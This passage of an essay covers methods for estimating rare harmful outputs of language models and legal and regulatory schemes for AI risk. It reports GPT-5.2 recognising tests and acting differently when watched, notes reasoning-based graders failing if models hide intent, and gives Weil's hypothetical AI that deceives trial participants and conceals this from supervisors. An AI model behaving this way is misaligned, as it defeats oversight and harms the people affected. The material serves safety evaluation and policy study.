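This means that the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, among 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1 in 60, among 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts in which every reply was harmless could therefore point to a serious problem at a larger scale.

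Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply by drawing a probability for each future query, taking the highest ones from the fitted line, and then combining all the probabilities. They found that the chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Jones and colleagues consider underestimates more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models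 with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that overestimates can cause false alarms or send auditors to the wrong place, and proposes a way of scoring estimates that counts both kinds of error.

A tenfold error is large for anyone pricing risk, but it is small compared with the uncertainty left by a clean test of 900 prompts, from which A would learn only that *p* is probably below 1 in 300. The main weakness is that in most of these experiments the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, because this took little computation, while a real model can express the same dangerous information in many ways. Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful reply. From 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts, they predicted the worst risks in the other 70% fairly accurately.

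In both studies, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same source, so neither shows what happens when users change their behaviour. Jones and colleagues also never forecast for more than about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. A would need to forecast that far to get from 2,000 test prompts to its 2 million replies.

### Rarer failures, with more or less access

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the problem for very small models with at most four layers. They set the temperature to zero, so that only the prompts were random, and asked how often a random prompt would make the model choose a particular next token. They ran over 4 billion prompts to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

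Importance sampling did best. A second approach, which fits a curve to the model's internal values and extends it to the rare cases, did worse but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in the second approach because importance sampling works only if somebody can find examples of the failure, which may be the hardest part for a well-trained model.

Iterative unalignment, a method Yang and colleagues published in autumn 2026, automatically finds a suitable altered copy of the model without starting from examples of the failure. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the copy. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about 95% of its estimates for these events were within a factor of 16 of the true probability.

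Most of the events were appearances of a particular word in the model's output. Yang and colleagues chose them because they could calculate the true probabilities independently, which nobody can yet do for rare harmful advice. They note that Angell and colleagues' reference counts go no lower than 1 in 10,000. So the most impressive results are for harmless events in small models, and we don't yet know how well they apply to outputs such as recommending a dangerous dose.

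ALE, the method of Reichherzer and colleagues, uses extrapolation rather than relying only on reweighting. It measures the failure rate in an altered model where failures are common, then uses the same replies to estimate how quickly the rate falls as the model gets closer to the original. With about 1,000 labelled replies per measurement, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the true rate. On some longer programming tasks, the altered model rarely made the same mistakes as the original, and reweighting gave answers as much as 77 times too low in one case and 11 times too high in another. ALE's estimates for those two cases were within a factor of about 1.3, though it missed by a factor of eight elsewhere.

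These methods need access to the inside of the model. RareTrap, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only to send prompts and read replies, so an outsider can use it on a commercial system. The researchers used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a high reasoning setting, would produce at least 20,000 tokens in answer to a randomly generated prompt:

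1. They sent 1,000 prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies exceeded 878 tokens.
2. They varied the prompts behind those replies, kept only variations that also exceeded 878 tokens, and found that a tenth of this new group exceeded 1,719.
3. They did the same again, and a tenth exceeded 8,118.
4. In the last group, about a third of the replies reached 20,000 tokens.

The probability is 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × about 1/3, or roughly 1 in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 replies, and plain sampling would have found about one case in that many. The method works because length varies by degree, so the search can approach the target gradually. A tester looking for dangerous doses would need a similar measure of how close a safe answer is to being dangerous.

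*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents another method that samples only from the original, unaltered model. It regularly shifts sampling effort to unfinished replies that look more likely to end in a failure.

| Method | What the tester needs | Rarest probability it has handled |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation (OpenAI) | Recent conversations with an earlier model | About 1 in 200,000 |
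| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The model's weights | About 1 in 10,000, when checked against full counts |
| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | The model's weights | About 1 in a billion, for chosen words |
| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from two versions of the model | About 1 in 100,000, for insecure code |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Only prompts and replies | About 1 in 4,000, for very long replies |

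*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier methods for estimating rare failures in language models don't guarantee that their estimates are accurate. The 3/*N* bound does have a guarantee, provided that the prompts are representative and the replies independent. A developer that wants to prove something about a very rare failure therefore has to choose between a sound method that probably needs more samples than it can collect and methods that need fewer samples but might be wrong without anybody noticing.

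### The number depends on the prompts

Suppose a developer publishes a failure probability of 1 in 10 million. No one can hold the developer to this number without knowing which prompts it covers.

To measure the effect of wording, Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million with the original wording and about 1 in 5 with the worst rewording. The average chance for this request therefore depends on how many people use the worst rewording, even though the model is the same. If everyone else uses the original, the average is about 3 in a million when one in 100,000 people use the worst rewording and about 200 in a million when one in 1,000 do.

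RareTrap's results vary in a similar way. Replacing the second, smaller model that helps generate its prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are suitable for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often a problem occurs in real use.

The probability of a harmful output depends on both the model and the distribution of prompts it receives. It can still be useful for accountability, just as a car's fuel consumption is useful to know even though it depends on the driver. But carmakers do not each choose their own test route. If two developers test their models on different prompts, the one that reports the lower probability may just have chosen easier prompts. Even a shared set of prompts will go out of date, and people who want to misuse a model will adapt to whatever it refuses.

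An average can also hide how unreliable a system is for someone who uses it often. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four similar ones. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Some drop is inevitable, since a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. All five models succeeded at least once in every group, so they could do every type of task, but not consistently.

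A developer could truthfully describe such a model as 100%, 97% or 86% successful. The single-try figure matters to somebody who asks a medical chatbot one question, but a nurse who relies on it all day needs to know how often it makes no mistakes over a whole shift.

### The number depends on the judge

Testers can't read 3 million replies themselves, so they use another model to judge which are harmful. If the true failure rate is 1 in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a test of 3 million replies will produce about 3,000 false alarms and three real failures. People can reread the flagged replies, but not the millions of others to find failures the judge missed. If the judge lacks the information that a certain dose is dangerous, it will pass every reply that recommends that dose, and more testing won't help. The 3/*N* bound then applies only to the rate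 of failures that the judge can detect.

False alarms do more damage in importance sampling. In the ten-draw example, the altered copy gave harmless replies half the time, while the original almost always gives them, so a typical harmless reply has a weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly calls one of them harmful, the estimate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5. A careful tester would notice that this reply had a far larger weight than the others judged harmful, and would read it. The risk of such errors is a reason to have people check the replies that contribute most to an estimate, and to be wary of published figures that haven't been checked this way.

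Some misbehaviour is hard to judge from the reply alone. OpenAI's graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. Williams and colleagues warn that this method will stop working if future models reason less openly or learn to hide what they intend.

### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it which came from tests. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every set of traditional tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of those replayed in simulated deployment, so the replayed conversations looked about as natural to the model as real ones.

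In the traditional alignment tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in between 1.2% and 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. A model can recognize a test without behaving differently, but the researchers found that this awareness affected GPT-5.2's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated deployments. A clean result on such a test might show only that the model behaves well when it thinks someone is checking.

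This leaves a gap in estimating the type of failure that injured A's customer. Replayed conversations are realistic, but they can't measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000. The methods that can estimate rarer failures have mostly used artificial prompts. Angell and colleagues describe a realistic model of ordinary users' requests as an extremely valuable next step. Such a model would help developers estimate the probability of these rarer failures in realistic use.

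### Who can check the estimate

The best data for estimating a developer's failure probability is its own traffic, which outsiders don't have. Williams and colleagues tested how much worse an outsider would do by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With the public data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Estimates from that data correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to catch a developer whose claims are wildly wrong, at least about fairly common problems. The method may work less well for companies other than OpenAI, because WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

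A developer also makes many choices that affect its estimate, even if it doesn't intend to mislead. OpenAI's study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, partly for privacy and partly for technical reasons. If failures are more common in the data a developer leaves out, its estimate will be too low.

As one protection, the developer can commit to its forecasts before release and publish the results afterwards. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before seeing the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model came out. If developers did this regularly, a company whose forecasts were always too low would soon stand out. But the check only works for failures common enough to count. If A forecasts 1 in 10 million, it should expect 0.2 harmful replies, and seeing none or one will hardly show whether the forecast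 was right.

With errors of this size, I would trust the estimates to show that a new model is worse than the last one well before I trusted them to set the amount of a fine. Suppose A's figure of 1 in 10 million could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Its expected harm is then between $20,000 and $2 million, and a filter that halves the risk prevents between $10,000 and $1 million of loss. If the filter costs $50,000, a court could not tell from the estimate whether Learned Hand's formula requires it. Comparisons are more dependable, because an error that affects two measurements equally cancels out when we compare them. For problems whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, OpenAI's simulations predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

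Someone also has to bear the remaining uncertainty. If a regulator charged A based on the best estimate of its failure probability, A would have little reason to look for failures that might raise the estimate. The regulator could instead base the charge on the upper bound. After 3 million clean test replies, A would pay as if its failure probability were 1 in a million, or $2 million for its 2 million customer replies. After 10 million clean replies, it would pay $600,000. A would then gain from testing more, but so would any large competitor that could better afford the tests.

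## Does luck even out for a company that gives billions of answers?

Developers A and B each expected 0.2 harmful replies from 2 million, so a single accident made their records look very different. If both grow to 10 billion replies a year and keep the same failure probability of 1 in 10 million, each can expect 1,000 harmful replies a year. A might produce 1,020 and B 985, and a regulator that counted them would treat the two companies almost alike.

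### How the spread shrinks

If replies fail independently and each has only a small chance of being harmful, the number of harmful replies follows the Poisson distribution. Write λ for the expected number, *np*. The chance of exactly *k* harmful replies is

P(*k*) = λᵏ · exp(−λ) / *k*!

If the number of harmful outputs follows a Poisson distribution with average λ, the chance of none is exp(−λ). The standard deviation, the count's typical distance from its average, is √λ. If traffic grows a hundredfold, the expected number also grows a hundredfold, but the standard deviation grows only tenfold.

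The table shows a company that gives a billion replies a year, where each harmful reply does $1 million of damage.

| Failure probability | Expected harmful replies | Standard deviation | Chance of none | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 32 | Effectively zero | $1 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 1 | 37% | $1 million |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 0.1 | 99% | $10,000 |

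If a company gives a billion answers a year, one in a million is harmful, and it pays $1 million for each harm, it would pay between about $940 million and $1.06 billion in 19 years out of 20. Paying for its expected harm in advance would cost $1 billion every year, so the choice would hardly affect its budget. If one answer in a billion is harmful, paying for each harm would cost nothing in 37% of years, $1 million in another 37%, and more in the rest. At one in 100 billion, the company would almost always pay nothing, and its hundredth harmful answer would take 10,000 years on average. The harm that actually occurs therefore becomes a poorer measure of risk as systems get safer.

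The total cost of harmful replies can also vary much more from year to year than their number. Suppose 1,000 replies a year are harmful, of which one on average causes a $100 million loss and the others cost $10,000 each. The expected harm is about $110 million a year, but in 37% of years there is no large loss and the company pays only about $10 million. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* calls a domain fat-tailed when its largest observation is about as big as the total. In such domains, averages stabilize very slowly, or not within any practical length of time.

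### Spreading losses over an activity

A company can treat regular losses as a running cost, and Keating bases a case for strict enterprise liability on this. Keating contrasts a "world of acts", in which individuals and small firms occasionally hurt somebody, with a "world of activities", in which enterprises repeat an operation so often that some accidents are certain. In the world of acts, making a careful person pay for an accident only moves a crushing loss from one unlucky party to another. But an enterprise in the world of activities can spread the cost among its customers, as Justice Traynor said of exploding bottles. Chance still determines which customer gets hurt, but it has little effect on how much the company pays.

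The argument fits AI harms that are frequent, separate and modest in size. If wrong doses, false accusations and faulty code cause 1,000 losses of $10,000 in a billion replies, the company can cover them all for a cent per reply.

With 2 million replies, A is too small to do this alone. But Keating also counts small firms as part of a large activity when contracts link them, as with gasoline haulers, refineries and filling stations. If 5,000 developers like A bought insurance together, they would expect 1,000 harmful replies in total, which is predictable enough for an insurer to charge each developer a steady premium.

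Many theorists of corrective justice object that pooling breaks the link between injurer and victim. Keating replies that imposing a risk and causing harm are separate events, just as buying a lottery ticket is separate from winning. Pooling also keeps part of the link, since the insurer pays only people hurt by its policyholders.

Keating's argument works only when accidents happen regularly. If all AI companies together expect a certain disaster once in 1,000 years, none of them can be confident that adding a little to the price of each reply will raise enough money before it happens. For that kind of harm, even the largest developer is still in the "world of acts", where luck doesn't even out.

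### When one flaw causes many harms

The Poisson figures depend on replies failing independently, but a company's customers may all use the same model. If an update made the model confuse two units of measurement, every parent who asked about a child's medicine might get a wrong dose until somebody noticed.

Suppose a company gives a billion replies a year and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing an update that produces a million harmful ones. If it causes no other harm, it would produce an average of 1,000 harmful replies a year, as many as a company that gives the same number of replies, each with an independent 1 in a million chance of being harmful. But the standard deviation of its yearly total is about 31,600, compared with 32 for the other company. On average, it will look perfectly safe in 999 years out of 1,000 and produce a million harmful replies in the remaining year.

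A real company may face both ordinary failures and bad updates, and we can infer little about the chance of a bad update from a steady count of ordinary failures. The company would have a 99% chance of going ten years without a bad update if the yearly chance of one were 1 in 1,000, and still an 82% chance if it were 1 in 50.

Insurance also works less well when failures are linked. *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell's (2005) survey of the economics of accident law, justifies working with average losses by assuming that risks are independent and the population is large. Five thousand developers that build on the same model do not have independent risks. One flaw could injure customers of all of them in the same week, so their insurer would face something closer to one very large risk than to 5,000 small ones.

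### Paying for harm and paying for risk

Even when harm is irregular, paying for it can give a company the same reasons to be careful as paying for the risk. In Shavell's model, an injurer spends *c* on care, and the probability of an accident that does harm *h* is *q*(*c*). The total cost to society is

*c* + *q*(*c*) · *h*.

A company that must pay for every accident expects to bear this cost, so it chooses the level of care that minimizes the total. It would choose the same level if the state instead charged it *q*(*c*) · *h* in advance and nothing after an accident.

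Liability, like Lewis's lottery for punishment, spares the state from measuring the risk, but a tax requires the state to measure it. Shavell (2010) points out in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* that a state that doesn't know how dangerous each company is can charge only an average rate. Suppose half of all replies come from companies whose replies are harmful 1 time in 100 million, half come from companies whose replies are harmful 1 time in a million, and each harmful reply does $10,000 of harm. The expected harm per reply is a hundredth of a cent for the safer companies and one cent for the others. A flat charge of about half a cent per reply would make the safer companies pay about 50 times what they should and the others about half. It would also give no company a reason to make its replies safer, because the charge would depend only on how many replies it gave.

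Liability has a different weakness in that many victims never sue. Someone who follows bad advice may not trace the loss to a chatbot, and a $200 loss is not worth a lawsuit. If a company causes $10 million of harm a year and lawsuits cover only 60% of it, the company pays $6 million. Shavell's solution is to hold the company fully liable for every harm that reaches a court and tax it for the rest. In the simplest version of the model, that tax would be $4 million.

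### A loss bigger than the company

Victims who do sue may find that the company cannot pay, in which case lawyers call it judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage the same as one that does $30,000.

Suppose an AI company has assets of $10 billion, and its system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company cannot lose more than $10 billion, so its expected liability is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that halved the risk for $50 million a year would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the company $5 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. If the same company had assets of $500 billion, the safeguard would save it $250 million a year, and it would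 buy it.

Negligence liability can work better than strict liability here, because a company that takes due care escapes liability altogether. If the safeguard costs $8 million, a company under strict liability leaves it out, because it still saves the company only $5 million. If courts would treat leaving it out as negligent, buying it saves the full $10 million, so the company buys it. If the safeguard cost $50 million, the company would refuse it under either rule.

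The company's managers may have even less at stake. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* observes that managers collect bonuses in good years and do not pay them back in bad ones, which rewards them for taking risks that rarely lead to losses. A manager who stays for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before the disaster.

Safety rules avoid this problem, because a regulator can require the $50 million safeguard whatever the company's assets. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether injurers can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know their systems better than any agency does, which is a reason to rely on liability, but the possible size of an AI disaster is a reason to regulate.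 Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, also published in 1984, concludes that using both is generally best. But if liability depends on whether a company followed the safety rules, the company may spend too much on compliance to avoid lawsuits, as Sarel argues in *Restraining ChatGPT*, a 2023 article on the European Union's proposals.

### Damages for near misses

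In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts make companies pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. When a smaller accident reveals a risk of an enormous one, courts would award punitive damages, which are damages beyond the victim's own loss.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining and conceals this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages. The punitive damages would total $2 billion, so the company would pay for the risk of catastrophe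 as well as for the injuries.

Weil's post *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one victim's punitive damages. In simplified notation, it is

*S* = *N* × (*v*/*V*) × (*e*/*E*).

Here *N* is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, *v* is the victim's loss, and *V* is the total compensable loss that the company should have expected to cause. The term *e* measures how far precautions against this type of injury would also reduce the risk of disaster, and *E* is the average of *e* over all the compensable injuries. If precautions that halved the trial injuries would cut the risk of disaster by only 10%, Weil sets *e* at 0.2. If *E* is 1, each participant's punitive damages would then fall from $20 million to $4 million.

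This last adjustment responds to a commenter on Weil's summary of the work, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, who worried that a company might prevent the small accidents that expose a dangerous system without removing the danger itself. Weil agrees that this could happen and therefore wants the formula to give heavy weight to the connection between the injury and the disaster.

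The scheme also needs near misses to be fairly common. Weil suggests a court could estimate *V*, an expected loss, from the harm the system actually did. Suppose the accident at the clinical trial had a one in ten chance of happening. If the court uses the actual loss of $10 million, the company pays $2 billion in one case out of ten, so it expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If the court uses the expected loss of $1 million, the total award rises to $20 billion. The expected payment is then $2 billion, which matches the risk, but a company with $10 billion cannot pay the full award. Weil accepts that liability will deter too little if developers are confident that near misses are unlikely.

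American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they hesitate to award large multiples of the victim's loss, such as the multiple of 200 in Weil's example. They also have no precedent for basing the award on a disaster that did not happen, so Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than court rulings.

Someone also has to estimate the 0.2%. If the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, the right award could be anywhere from $200 million to $20 billion, and current methods can be off by that much even when they estimate the chance of a single harmful reply. One of Weil's two replies is that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. That is true, but a safety rule can often work with a rough estimate. To justify the $50 million safeguard, a regulator needs to know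 only that the yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster is above 1 in 10,000, whereas punitive damages are directly proportional to the jury's figure.

Weil also replies that a jury knows more than a regulator did, because it has seen how the system failed. But in the formula, *N* is what a reasonable person would have estimated before training or deployment. Weil says experts may use the accident to choose which disasters to examine, but must not let it change their estimates of how likely those disasters were. Jurors may find this hard, as the mock jurors in the drawbridge experiment did even when a judge warned them about hindsight.

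### Making developers insure

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. Developers would start paying premiums as soon as they deployed such a system, so this measure depends less on near misses. It also gives an insurer a say, and the insurer may be more cautious than the developer. In February 2026 Weil was still presenting insurance, strict liability and punitive damages as one framework, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026).

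Few companies would voluntarily insure in full against a loss far larger than their assets. At a fair price, insuring against a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a $1 trillion loss costs $1 billion a year. If the company has $10 billion, 99% of that premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory liability insurance tends to make companies more careful if insurers can observe how much care they take, and less careful if insurers cannot. A fully insured company no longer risks its own assets, so its premium has to reward safety. An insurer can easily check that an AI developer ran a test, but it is much harder to judge whether the test would have caught a very rare failure.

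An insurer's money can run out too. If the law required $50 billion of cover, the company and its insurer could together pay $60 billion, or 6% of the loss. Lawfare has published a proposal for "shared residual liability" among frontier AI firms. If this meant ten companies with $10 billion each had to cover whatever the responsible one could not pay, they could raise $100 billion, or 10% of the loss. Each would have a reason to watch the others, but careful companies would pay for their competitors' mistakes.

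### Charging for the risk in advance

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort. Developers that train models above a certain size would have to pay it a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster. Trout acknowledges that the government could not compensate anyone for human extinction, but the fee could still deter developers from risking it.

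Shavell notes that a company can often afford a tax on expected harm even when it could never pay for the harm itself. The company with $10 billion cannot pay $1 trillion, but it might be able to pay $1 billion a year if its business is worth that much. It would also buy the $50 million safeguard if doing so cut its tax by $500 million.

Past government schemes have not priced risk this finely. American nuclear operators paid an indemnity fee based on each plant's maximum power. Trout points out that this gave them no reason to take more care once they had settled the design. To set better fees, Trout would survey experts, including the developers, every year and score their answers with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert estimates the risk and predicts what the others will answer. The method pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted,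 and under certain assumptions experts earn the most by answering honestly. A developer would still gain by understating its own risk, so the agency could ignore that developer's answers when setting its fee.

Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk is practical, because it is much harder to estimate the danger that one laboratory decision adds than the damage that a ton of carbon dioxide does. Trout thinks that punitive damages would send developers a vague and noisy signal, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Trout's survey rewards experts for honesty, but honest experts can all be wrong about an event that none of them has seen.

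A fee based on a badly wrong risk estimate could still work better than liability capped at the company's assets. If the experts estimated the risk at a tenth of its true level, the company with $10 billion would pay $100 million a year, ten times its expected liability. Halving the risk would then save it $50 million a year, exactly what the safeguard costs. But if they estimated the risk at ten times its true level, a single year's fee would be $10 billion, everything the company has.

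## What probability of harm should stop a release?

A fee for risk can discourage a dangerous release, but a regulator or the developer's own safety team must still decide whether to allow it. When developer A asks for permission, no customers have used its system yet, so the decision has to be based on the system's output distribution and the requests A expects to receive. A's test replies matter only as evidence of how the system would respond to customers.

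### From tolerable harm to a failure probability

Suppose a regulator decides that it can tolerate *k* serious harms a year from a system that gives *n* replies a year. The expected number of harmful replies is *np*, so the system meets the limit if *np* ≤ *k*, or

*p* ≤ *k*/*n*.

If A gives 2 million replies a year and the regulator tolerates one serious harm a year, *p* must not exceed 1 in 2 million. A's failure probability is 1 in 10 million, well within that limit. If A grows to 10 billion replies a year, the limit falls to 1 in 10 billion, and the same system exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

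A service that gives a billion replies a day gives 365 billion a year. If one harm a year is tolerable, *p* can be at most 1 in 365 billion, or about 3 in a trillion. This limits only the average number of harms. If replies fail independently, a system exactly at the limit has a 26% chance of causing two or more harms in a given year, and a regulator who wants at most a 5% chance of any harm in a year would need *p* to be below about 1 in 7 trillion.

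No existing test can measure rates this low in realistic use. Replaying past conversations is unlikely to detect failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000, and at a billion replies a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a day. By the 3/*N* rule, showing with 95% confidence that a failure would happen no more than once a year on average would require simulating three years of traffic without a failure before release.

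### Rates for common harms, arguments for catastrophes

Limits on milder harms are much easier to check. Suppose the regulator tolerates 10 million mildly misleading answers a year from the same service, or about one in every 36,500 conversations. At that rate, a replay of a million conversations would contain about 27 such answers. A system twice as bad would produce about 55, a large enough difference to notice.

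The regulator would also have to set the temperature and the number of replies per prompt. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that models with similar scores on a short test could have substantially different failure rates under repeated sampling. A release rule based on the short test would therefore treat those models as equally safe.

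For a harm like an engineered pandemic, the tolerable number is far below one a year, and nobody can wait for a few cases to estimate a rate. OpenAI accepts that its replay method does not cover such risks, and relies instead on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and on targeted analysis of rare failures.

Developers can test what a model is able to do instead of counting its failures. If experts with full access cannot get a model to design a working weapon, ordinary users are unlikely to manage it either. The developer then doesn't need to estimate which prompts users will send, or how often. But this works only while the model lacks the ability, and only if the experts tried hard enough to find out.

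Once a model might have the dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in 1 of 10,000 attempts to extract them, and a separate filter misses 1 dangerous reply in 1,000. If the two fail independently, instructions get through once in 10 million attempts. If half of the attempts that get past the model also get past the filter, the rate is once in 20,000. The safety argument therefore depends much more on whether the safeguards share a weakness than on the exact failure rate of either one.

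*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using a tolerable level of risk to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards, instead of relying on risk estimates alone to approve each release. For example, suppose ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and society will accept an extra risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from AI. Each group's chance can then rise by at most another 1 in 10,000, which would double it. Testers would have to ask whether the model could cause that doubling, which is still a hard question, but they can study it with experiments on novices.

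### Per reply, per user or per year

A limit on the probability of harm per reply holds small and large developers to the same standard, whereas a yearly limit per developer is stricter for large ones. If every developer may cause one serious harm a year, 5,000 small companies may cause 5,000 in total, while one company with the same total traffic may cause only one. A large company could then meet the rule by splitting itself up. A limit per reply avoids this problem but lets total harm grow with use. A regulator that cares about the total would have to cap harm for the whole industry and divide the allowance among developers, most simply in proportion to traffic.

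A limit per user expresses the risk to one person. Suppose the service with a billion replies a day has 500 million users. One death a year would then be a risk of 1 in 500 million for each user. If the regulator allowed each user a risk of 1 in 2 million a year, that would add very little to the risks of ordinary life, but the service could cause 250 deaths a year.

Averages over users can also hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose A's harmful replies all concern medicine for babies, which accounts for 1 request in 10,000. The failure probability is 1 in 10 million overall but 1 in 1,000 for these requests. A parent who asks 20 such questions has about a 2% chance of getting a dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues define a measure that would help, the share of prompts whose chance of producing a harmful reply exceeds a set level. A regulator could limit that share as well as the average,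 so that a developer could not use safe answers to most people to offset a very dangerous answer to a few.

The regulator could instead require each model to be at least as safe as the last one. This is practical because comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates. But such a rule allows whatever risk the first model posed, and it can also be too strict. When OpenAI simulated its employees' use of coding agents, it found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more than GPT-5.4 in most of the categories it examined. A rule against any increase would have kept GPT-5.5 out of use, even if the increases were slight and the model was much more useful.

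Comparing a system's error rate with people's makes most sense when the system replaces those people. If customers would otherwise ask a pharmacist who gives a dangerous dose once in a million answers, blocking A's system would expose them to ten times the risk. The pharmacist's error rate is the wrong comparison if customers would otherwise have read the label on the bottle.

A developer might also compare its risk with what its competitors already impose, which Anthropic calls marginal risk. This comparison can excuse serious risks. Ten companies that each run a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of disaster create a combined yearly risk of about 1%, yet each can say that stopping alone would remove only a tenth of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) limits the company's use of this argument. It requires Anthropic to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if the company's share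 is small, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require that any failure condition that would destroy an airliner be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at no more than 1 in a billion per flight hour. According to the European guidance, airliners historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited the total probability of such failures to 1 in 10 million per flight hour. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 1 in a billion for each.

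In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that an average person living near it already faces. That added risk would be at most about 1 in 2 million a year. The Commission also uses a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core. At that rate, 400 reactors would have one such accident every 25 years on average.

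| Event | Highest target probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| One type of catastrophic failure in an airliner | 1 in a billion | Flight hour |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| Accidental death of a person living near a reactor | About 1 in 2 million | Year |
| Serious harm from an AI service (one a year, a billion replies a day) | 1 in 365 billion | Reply |

The AI figure looks by far the strictest mostly because it is measured per reply, which is a small unit. The service gives about 42 million replies an hour, so its allowance is about 1 in 9,000 per hour of operation. For a customer who receives 20 replies an hour, the allowance is about 1 in 18 billion per hour of use, roughly 18 times as strict as the limit for one type of failure in an airliner. An air crash can also kill hundreds of people, whereas the AI allowance was for harm to one.

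Engineers in both industries estimate the probability of an accident by measuring how often pumps, valves and sensors fail, then calculating how likely it is that several will fail together. They do not wait for accidents, because testing an aircraft for a billion hours would take 114,000 years. The calculation works because they know which combinations of failures cause an accident and have long records for each part. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model comes to recommend a dangerous dose.

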